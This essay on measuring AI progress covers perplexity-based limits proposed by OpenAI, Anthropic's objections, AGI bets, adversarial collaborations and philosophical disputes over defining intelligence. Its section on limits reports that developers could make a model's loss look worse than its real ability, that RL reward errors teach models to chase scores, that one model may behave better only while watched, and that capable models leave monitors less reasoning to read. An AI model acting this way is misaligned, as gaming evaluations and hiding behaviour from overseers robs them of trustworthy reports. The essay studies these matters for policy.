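On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as confidence in safeguards grew. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

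Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a unit for such a limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should compare their models by how well they predict text. Under this proposal, developers would promise not to cross a given level on that measure until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone.

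*Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next token of a text it hasn't seen. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

perplexity = e^loss

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm, also called *log-perplexity* or pretraining loss, and lower is better.

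Tokens are an awkward unit because models divide text differently. Imagine two models that give a 100-byte passage exactly the same overall probability, with a total loss of 40. If one splits the passage into 20 tokens, its loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other splits it into 25, its loss is 1.6 and its perplexity 5. The second looks better but has predicted nothing better. Dividing by bytes removes the difference:

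bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the whole text) / number of bytes

Both models score about 0.58. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) treats the variation between tokenisers as a serious obstacle, but this is probably the easiest problem to solve. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. Staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, considered this their best test because they knew the code wasn't public, but that also means no other company can use it. Anthropic has since published losses between 0.313 and 0.225, while OpenAI's run from about 0.99 down to 0.732, and the two sets of numbers don't show whose models predict better. To compare them, a third party would have to keep a secret text and test everyone's models on it.

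### The case for perplexity

Perplexity corrects one of the main faults of training compute, which is that it doesn't reflect better algorithms. If a new algorithm produces a stronger model from the same number of operations, perplexity falls. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) preferred it to compute for this reason, though he wasn't sure it was the right measure for setting limits.

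The loss also stays useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks, because it can keep falling after models get nearly every question right. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, including some that nobody has written a test for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. The 2024 work on emergent abilities supports part of this case, because it found that scores on exam questions began to rise at about the same loss in models of different sizes.

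The published figures also showed an acceleration that benchmarks had shown less clearly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Caputo had reported growing evidence in 2025 that pretraining was hitting a wall, but if it was, the slowdown didn't last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

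Pachocki himself conceded several weaknesses, including that nobody knows the floor, which is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and a newer, unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. The newer model removed about 18% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but nearly half if the floor is 0.7.

There is also no human baseline. Altman and Brockman want limits relative to people, but a loss of 0.7 doesn't show how far a model exceeds people at any task. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A company could still set a limit at the current loss, but it couldn't predict which abilities a further drop would bring.

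### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised the disclosure and called loss "an excellent research tool", but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心, 2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. Capability here means a score on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

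| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss but differed by 22 points in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

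Over longer periods, loss falls as capability rises. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 had both the company's lowest loss, 0.225, and its highest capability score, 186.3. But the capability gain that accompanies a given drop in loss varies widely. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, capability rose by 4.7 points while loss fell by only 0.002. Between Fable 5.2 and the November model, capability rose by 6.9 points while loss fell by 0.012. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower capability score. Loss is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of progress over several years, but a poor way to decide which of two recent models is more capable.

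### How a limit changes the number

Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond to a limit on perplexity. People usually cite Goodhart's warning about using statistics for control when developers make a model look better than it is, but under such a limit developers would benefit from making it look worse.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. The model could still be very useful, but its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite. Auditors would notice that, but much smaller changes would be enough to make a model look less capable. If a developer altered a model to give every correct token 3% less probability, its loss would rise by −ln(0.97), or about 0.03. That is the whole gap in loss between GPT-6.2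 Astra and OpenAI's stronger unreleased model, and the alteration need not change which token the model ranks highest.

Companies could also distort a model's loss without meaning to cheat. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions changes to the learning rate near the end of training and training goals other than predicting the next token. Both are ordinary research choices, so an auditor would struggle to tell which ones count as gaming. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company loses almost nothing by making it worse. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to ship a worse product or misreport its results. Kaplan is right that this makes the index harder to game downwards, although a company could also lower its score by testing a model without its best tools.

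Training compute can become a less reliable proxy for capability even if nobody games it, because algorithms improve. A legal threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Kaplan expects that a developer may eventually be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations.

The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. Among four models that went through the same later training, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan admits that this evidence is thin.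 Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better only while watched.

OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning. This is a risk because it leaves human monitors less to read. Kaplan answers that the AI systems used as monitors will improve as well, but neither company has shown that these monitors will improve fast enough.

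Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms and still favour a limit. They think an incomplete limit would gain time and that companies could amend it as they found loopholes. They worry more about unused algorithmic progress. If researchers keep finding better methods but can't apply them to large models, capability could jump as soon as someone lifts or breaks the limit.

Much of this disagreement depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve capability without a better pretrained model. A cap on pretraining would slow overall progress if those gains soon end, but would mostly redirect effort if they continue. Researchers could test this by holding one pretrained model fixed and recording how its capability grows with further training. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 were large, but they came early in the method's use, when improvements were probably easiest to find.

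### When to replace a proxy

The two companies partly agree on what to measure. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic is also willing to slow pretraining, and announced on November 30 that it would delay its next large run by at least six weeks. But the companies want to limit somewhat different things. Altman and Brockman are concerned with how far AI exceeds people, while Kaplan is concerned with AI improving itself without human oversight, which is closer to the subject of Anthropic's research threshold.

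Any such limit involves a trade-off between precision and validity. An outside body could check a loss of 0.720 to three decimal places on a fixed text, but loss is only loosely related to danger. "Able to do AI research without supervision" is much closer to what people fear, but experts could argue for months over whether a model had reached it. Precision matters more when crossing the line only means filing a report, because a wrong answer does little harm and a long argument takes a lot of time and effort. The argument is worth having before an order to stop development. A precise proxy can also trigger the slower test, provided the threshold is set to miss very few dangerous models.

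Every proxy has exceptions, so a few aren't enough reason to abandon one. It matters more whether moving the cut-off would fix them. If most of the capable models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations used more than 10²⁵, legislators can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. But no limit on loss would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 had the lower loss despite being the weaker model. When no cut-off separates the more capable models from the less capable ones, regulators need a different measure or an additional one.

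The replacement also has to do better on models released after its supporters chose it. AECI looks more valid than loss partly because Anthropic built it from capability tests, so we would expect it to agree with other capability tests. A fairer trial would record loss, compute and AECI for each new model, then check which best predicted the model's results on separate tests of hacking or unsupervised research. Even that trial would favour AECI somewhat, because no company has yet had to keep a model's AECI score below a limit.

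## Bets and joint studies between opponents

OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a way to measure AI progress when they already knew how their own models scored on it. People who disagree can avoid this problem by agreeing on a test before they know the result. Some do so by betting, and others by designing a study together.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about AI progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks in the bet. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

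If p is the probability that Brundage wins, he breaks even when

p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000

which gives p = 20/22, or about 91%. The odds reveal much less about Marcus, because the bet favours him if he puts Brundage's chances anywhere below 91%. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a page on a forecasting website, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability, he should expect to lose about $16,300.

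Both men also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner gains only the choice of charity. The break-even point stays the same, but losing costs Brundage less than an ordinary $20,000 loss would, so the bet is weaker evidence of his confidence.

| Task | How clear is the pass condition? |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Fairly clear, apart from the laughing |
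| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Fairly clear, but "reliably" has no percentage |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Judges can check the facts, but New York Times quality is a matter of taste |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Fairly clear, but there is no list of games |
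| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Invented cases are easy to find, but persuasiveness is debatable |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | The length is clear, but testing can't prove that a program has no bugs |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement | Open to argument |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms | Open to argument |
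| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms | Open to argument |
| 10. Convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Clear: 20 papers out of 20 |

The last task was much vaguer at first. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, and after a discussion with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, the bettors added the rule of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

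Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If the judges reject every AI-written book, every AI-written screenplay and every AI discovery, he loses even if AI does the other seven tasks perfectly. The bet could therefore depend on its least precise criteria.

The two men must agree on the judges, who then have broad discretion and can take months to decide. A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. This protects Brundage if no company attempts the obituary task. But like the profit test in OpenAI's contract, the rule requires someone to judge what a system could do.

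On September 2, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. This is one bettor's opinion, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games are good evidence of progress on the fourth task, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. OpenAI also used Astra to formalise its Navier–Stokes proof. This is only one proof, not 20 papers, but it suggests that the tenth task is within reach.

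The same proof is a candidate for the ninth task. *Crossed Wires* (Sidley, 2026) discusses what such breakthroughs mean for scientific prizes and credit, and mentions a dispute over the data OpenAI used. The judges would have to decide how much people contributed to the proof, and whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, counts as science.

For the seventh task, Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists prizes won by works that involved AI, including two that fall well short of a Pulitzer. A Japanese web novel won a grand prize in 2025, and its author said that AI had produced a large majority of it. An AI-written story took second prize in a Chinese contest that gave awards to about 90 of its roughly 200 entries.

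Much of the argument about the tasks an ordinary adult could do is probably about reliability, as it was for Ana and Ben. Marcus complains that models still make things up, but the bet doesn't specify a required success rate for these tasks.

### Barnett's second attempt

A forecaster with no opponent can also rewrite a vague question. In *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), Barnett asked Metaculus users to predict when a single AI system would meet four conditions. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model Ferrari from instructions, average 90% on a large set of exam questions and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

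Even these conditions exist in more than one version. A copy on another site, also titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires at least 75% in every exam subject. The version saved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* in March 2026 requires only the 90% average. A system that averaged over 90% but scored 60% in one subject would therefore pass the second version and fail the first.

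In July 2022 Barnett opened a replacement question on Metaculus, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which he considered clearer and more thorough. The conversation must last at least two hours, and both the judges and the AI's human competitors must be experts on how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human competitors.

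With five people in the test, no more than half the judges may rank the AI last if it is to pass. If the judges couldn't tell it from the people, each would have a one in six chance of ranking it last. An AI can therefore pass while being fairly easy to spot, but everyone knows the pass mark in advance.

The new question is stricter about conversation but drops the robot, exam and programming requirements. In October 2025, forecasters expected an AI to meet the new conditions in May 2029, more than four years before the date forecast for the old ones. Different groups of people answered the two questions, but dropping the robot requirement probably explains much of the gap.

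A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about a forecasting group's estimates, points out two other omissions. Experts might still be able to tell an AI from a person after it had transformed the economy, and an AI could pass the test but have little economic effect because it was too expensive or restricted by law. The replacement is a better test of whether an AI can pass for a person, but it doesn't show what else the AI can do.

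### Turning "powerful AI" into milestones

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Later that year, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this prediction testable. Redwood took powerful AI to mean AI that could almost completely automate AI research, the remote work at most scientific companies, and most remote office jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

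To avoid waiting until then, Redwood worked backwards to what Anthropic should expect along the way.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day of human work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | Not applicable | All research engineering |
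| March 2027 | Not applicable | Powerful AI exists |

The author gave this outcome a 6% chance and said in advance that this would rise to about 15% if the June row came true. The author expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row. Both sides could therefore check the milestones throughout 2026.

Redwood suggested estimating the task lengths by halving METR's 50% time horizons, since work inside AI companies is harder than METR's tasks. Halving reduces Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in March to six hours, close to the one-day milestone. It reduces the working week that Faisal reported in November to about two and a half days, if the figure refers to 50% success. That is far short of many months, but well beyond the author's own forecast for December. By contrast, in an October poll, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as fast, more than the September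 milestone required, though METR gave the poll little weight. Redwood had warned that speed-ups would be hard to adjudicate.

The milestones in the rewrite are mostly about engineering, so they would miss an AI that was brilliant at biology but mediocre at running software projects. Redwood also had to guess what Anthropic meant, including what probability "we expect" implied, which it put at about 50%. So Anthropic could reject the milestones without contradicting anything it had said.

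### Designing a study together

An *adversarial collaboration* avoids that weakness because both sides help to design the test. According to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe the method as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests.

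Opponents often start by agreeing on how to measure the concept in dispute. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) tested three rival hypotheses about whether people's politics affect how rigid their beliefs are. The collaborators defined rigidity as a failure to update beliefs in line with evidence, and registered their plans before running two studies with 6,181 people in total.

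The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried the method on a much larger disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 sceptics included nine "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The 11 worried participants were experts referred by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

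The study ran for eight weeks in spring 2023. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the small movement wasn't all due to the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

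Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions with answers due by about 2030 that would change their minds the most. In a good crux, the two sides expect different answers, and the answer matters to them. Suppose a worried forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. Their current estimate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. A sceptic gives the ability a 20% chance and would put the risk at 2% if it appears and 0.1% if it doesn't, for a current estimate of about 0.5%. If the true chance is 50%, their estimates after the answer will average 17.5% and about 1%, so the question should close about a third of the gap. If both had given the ability a 50% chance from the start, their estimates would already be 17.5% and about 1%, and on average the answer would not bring them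 any closer.

The best question in the study did far less. It was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

### What the participants learned from the gap

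Most of the gap remained. Misunderstanding wasn't the main cause, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also shared a definition of "catastrophe" and still differed by a factor of more than 150, so their dispute is substantive by Chalmers's test.

The sceptics and the worried group also agreed on some things that people often argue about. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction and large falls in population or well-being. The groups differed most over speed. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

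This disagreement came from different habits of reasoning. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. Benchmarks due by 2030 are unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

A funder who wants to inform both groups should pay for tests of dangerous abilities, because both said such results would shift their views. Another debate about AI's near-term economic effects would change few participants' views of the risk. The worried participants most wanted evidence about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics most wanted evidence about lethal technologies and AI seeking power, so a result that reassures one group may not reassure the other.

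These findings come from 22 people whom FRI chose because they disagreed strongly, so they may not describe the wider public. Some of the questions were also ambiguous. One reader asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people deferred to AI advisers that faithfully served their interests. Two people could give very different dates just because they answered this question differently.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presented the study in a peer-reviewed journal. FRI has also checked forecasts from an earlier tournament on existential risk. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the September 2025 check found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated near-term AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that were later achieved.

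This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about the next few years of AI. It matters less for their estimates of the risk by 2100, because short-term expectations explained little of that gap. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly points out that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because some consider benchmarks a poor guide to it.

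### The letter of a criterion and its point

One objection to all these methods is that they reward people for meeting the wording of a criterion but not its purpose. Prediction markets provide many examples. *Mantic Monday*, a column on such markets, describes traders betting over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, then arguing about whether his jacket was one. Another market, on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town, relied on a research institute's maps. Hours before the deadline, the map wrongly showed the town as captured, and the market paid out accordingly. The institute later called the change unauthorised.

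More precise rules help only up to a point, because nobody can list every case in advance. Precision can also make a criterion less valid. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) defined a crash using only revenue figures, such as whether OpenAI's annual revenue would be below $1.6 billion. Anyone can check that, but OpenAI took in over three times as much in the first quarter of 2026 alone, so AI companies could lose most of their market value without meeting the definition. The bettors admitted that a crash was hard to define.

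But people who bet in good faith can settle without insisting on the exact wording of the bet. In March 2025 Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, a number theory paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt would pay $750 if he lost and receive $250 if he won, so he needed to be at least 75% sure of winning. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced Astra's results on several long-standing problems. He said that AI had not yet met the criterion but that he expected it to do so very soon.

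Litt also explained how the criterion differed from what he had in mind. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but AI turned out to do excellent work in only a small part of mathematics. The bet still served its purpose, because it led him to say publicly which of his expectations had been wrong.

It probably helped that only $750 was at stake. Microsoft would hardly have given up hundreds of millions of dollars a month because OpenAI was about to reach AGI. When a lot of money depends on a finding, each side has a strong reason to insist on the exact wording, so both the wording and the adjudicator need to be chosen more carefully.

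Marcus and Brundage stated the intent of their bet and gave the judges discretion, which makes a technicality less likely to decide it but gives the loser more room to blame the judges. The two bettors could reduce that risk by writing down now what each would conclude about AI if it managed seven tasks, and how those conclusions would change if it managed eight.

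## When the dispute is about values or good faith

Marcus and Brundage could bet because both wanted to know what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Some philosophers and critics of AI research doubt that people arguing over "intelligence" or "AGI" usually share a factual question like this. People also use these words to express approval, so an argument over a definition may partly be about what deserves approval, and better tests won't end it.

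### Concepts that people never stop contesting

The philosopher Gallie gave the classic account of such arguments in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). One person may think democracy is mainly the power of citizens to remove a government, another that it is an equal chance for everyone to hold office, and a third that it is continuous participation in politics. Gallie observed that they keep arguing even after they notice that they mean different things, and that each side defends its own use as the proper one, often with good arguments. This is a difficulty for the measurement approach, which starts by pointing out these differences.

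Gallie illustrated the idea of an *essentially contested* concept with an imaginary sport like skittles. It has no points or referees, and the champions are whoever plays best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction, and the supporters of each call their own team the champions. A concept can be contested in this way if people use it to praise an achievement, the achievement has several parts, people can reasonably rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as doing well. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the concept.

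Gallie added two conditions to distinguish these concepts from confusion, where people use one word for two unrelated things. All sides must accept the same exemplar, and their rivalry must plausibly help preserve or develop what they value in it.

Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" has several of these features but leaves open whether the rival camps share an exemplar. The human mind is an obvious candidate. Chollet emphasises how efficiently people learn, Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise how many abilities an educated adult has, and OpenAI's charter emphasises how much useful work people do. If the human mind is their shared exemplar, these camps resemble the skittles teams, and no test result alone will make them agree on one definition.

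### Values inside the tests

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Anyone who decides which behaviour counts as intelligent is also deciding which behaviour is desirable. OpenAI's charter counts only economically valuable work in its definition of AGI, which implies that other work matters less. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their levels of AGI, although these are no harder to turn into tests than other tasks. The Coffee Test, by contrast, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Such choices can influence which systems people build, even though they look technical.

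People have long had similar disputes about human intelligence tests. Critics point out that teachers' expectations and the fear of confirming a stereotype affect some groups' scores more than others'. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues read this as a warning that researchers can make a concept measurable by dropping the parts of its meaning that their tests don't measure. The same could happen to AGI, and two opponents might then agree on a score only because it leaves out what they were arguing about.

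Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in a later paper, *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), that the field should give up AGI as its guiding goal. They think the shared word creates an illusion of consensus, and that a vague goal makes it easy to interpret almost any experiment afterwards as progress. They recommend several specific goals instead, and want more disciplines and communities to help choose them.

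Their call for specific goals fits the measurement approach well. But they are sceptical of benchmarks such as Chollet's ARC puzzles, which they fear will become one more leaderboard for companies to compete on. They also object to leaving the choice of goals to the people who build AI, and making the test more precise wouldn't resolve that objection.

### Arguing about how to use a word

Dropping a disputed word, as in Chalmers's test for verbal disputes, may end an argument between people who mean different things by it, but often it doesn't. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) show why in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. Two cooks taste the same chili, and one calls it spicy while the other says it isn't. They may agree completely about how it tastes but have different cut-offs for "spicy". They still disagree about whether to call it spicy, which matters because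 nobody will add more spice once everyone in the kitchen calls it that.

Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which people argue for their own way of using a word by using it that way. In a more serious example, two people disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. One follows the United Nations and counts any severe suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. The other follows a former US Justice Department definition that required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or lasting damage to the body. Each may be right by their own definition, but they are also arguing about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

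They give Pluto as another example. Astronomers agree on the facts about Pluto, so their dispute can be verbal in Chalmers's sense, but it can still include a real disagreement about which classification to teach and use. Ana and Ben may be in a similar position if their company gives the model any job that AI "can do", because whoever wins the argument over the phrase also decides which jobs the model gets.

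Chalmers's test still helps the two people find the practical question. If they stop saying "torture", they can ask whether interrogators may waterboard prisoners, although the test doesn't answer that question.

### Judging a definition by its purpose

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed improving concepts through *explication*, which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that suits a particular purpose, without claiming to have found its true meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap wanted the new concept to be precise, similar to the old one, useful in further work and as simple as those aims allow. It needn't match the old one everywhere. For example, biologists stopped classifying whales as fish, although many people called them fish, because the new grouping was more useful for research.

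One concept can have several replacements for different purposes, and none of them is the correct one. De Benedetto (2023) notes that even how precise a replacement needs to be depends on the task.

Carnap's work on the word "confirms" shows how explication can end an argument. Suppose two people have agreed on a definition of AGI, and a new test result raises the probability that a model meets it from 1% to 20%. One says the result confirms that the model is AGI, and the other says it doesn't. Carnap distinguished two meanings:

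incremental confirmation: P(H | E) > P(H)

absolute confirmation: P(H | E) > a stated cut-off

The result confirms the hypothesis in the first sense, because the hypothesis's probability rises from 1% to 20%, but not in the second, because 20% is below the 50% cut-off. Once the two people use separate terms for these senses, they have nothing left to dispute. The distinction is easy to miss, and Carnap himself blurred it in parts of his first edition.

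The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so losing the original problem may be a gain. This answer is convincing for "confirms", because scientists can keep both meanings. It is less convincing for "intelligence" if whoever redefines the word drops the evaluation without saying so.

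When a dispute over a definition is about values, people can state those values separately, as the purpose of the measurement. An employment ministry can say that it wants to protect workers and therefore measures how much paid work AI can do. Its values determine what it measures, but anyone can check the figures, and a critic who thinks its priorities are wrong can still use them.

### When the parties disagree about the purpose

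Stating a purpose doesn't help much if the other side rejects it. Imagine that a government will pay for retraining once AI can do "most work". In trials, a system does 80% of paid work as well as people do, but only 10% of unpaid work, such as caring for relatives. A business group wants to count only paid work, and a carers' charity wants to count both kinds equally. If w is the weight given to paid work, the system's overall score is

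0.8w + 0.1(1 − w)

The business group sets w at 1 and gets 80%, while the charity sets it at 0.5 and gets 45%. The score passes one half when w is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. Someone who gives paid work a weight of 60% therefore reaches the same verdict as the business group, despite valuing care much more. The remaining dispute is about whether paid work deserves more than 57% of the weight, which further trials of the system can't settle.

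The two groups may still agree if they ask what the retraining is for. If it is meant for people who lose their wages, the charity might accept a measure based on paid work and campaign separately for carers. If they also disagree about its purpose, the government has to decide by a procedure that both accept as fair. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2024 for democratic and participatory ways to make such choices. The case for these methods is strong when the definition triggers a public duty, and much weaker when a laboratory is choosing a test for its own research.

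Values can also affect the trial itself. A business owner and a carer might disagree about whether a machine had looked after someone "as well as" a relative would. The government should therefore publish the separate scores and the grading rules, so that others can apply their own weights or grade the work again. Some disagreement about values would remain, but it would be visible.

Evidence can also change what people value in a contested concept. Gallie imagined a wavering supporter who watches a rival team play brilliantly, sees the point of its style and changes sides. He considered this rational, because supporters of other teams can see the force of the performance even if it doesn't convert them. Similarly, someone who equates intelligence with knowledge might change their mind after watching a very knowledgeable model fail to learn a simple game.

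### Who benefits from a vague word

Hanna and Bender (2025) are more suspicious of the people who use the term "AGI". In *The Myth of AGI*, they say that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic interests of those trying to build it, or the beliefs of fringe movements. In their view, the vague promise of AGI helps technology leaders avoid accountability while they collect billions in investment and public money. They say it helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They advise readers to ask which social or political problems someone who talks about AGI wants to cover up.

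Vagueness can be profitable, because nobody can show that an undefined promise has failed. But OpenAI and Microsoft, each with a lot of money at stake, eventually found the term "AGI" a liability and stopped relying on it. A precise definition can also serve someone's interests. The reported $100 billion profit test, for example, protected OpenAI's early investors. Clearer wording therefore doesn't remove the need for an independent adjudicator.

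Hanna and Bender's argument also rests partly on the factual claim that chatbots are proficient only at predicting words. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games count against that claim, regardless of who profits. Similarly, the fact that Hanna and Bender's article recommends their own book, *The AI Con*, is no reason to reject what they say.

As Aguilera Briones points out, a definition isn't made false by a company profiting from it, but it is less suitable as a public standard, like a safety rule written by the firm it regulates. The motive is a reason to have someone else apply the definition, and perhaps to have someone else write it.

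Nor does choosing a convenient definition show that a person is dishonest. Honest people often join organisations whose goals they already believe in, and their work draws their attention to the evidence for those goals. Suppose that 20% of the people making public claims about AGI are dishonest, that 90% of these prefer a definition that helps their employer, and that 60% of the honest ones do too. The chance that someone with a convenient definition is dishonest is then

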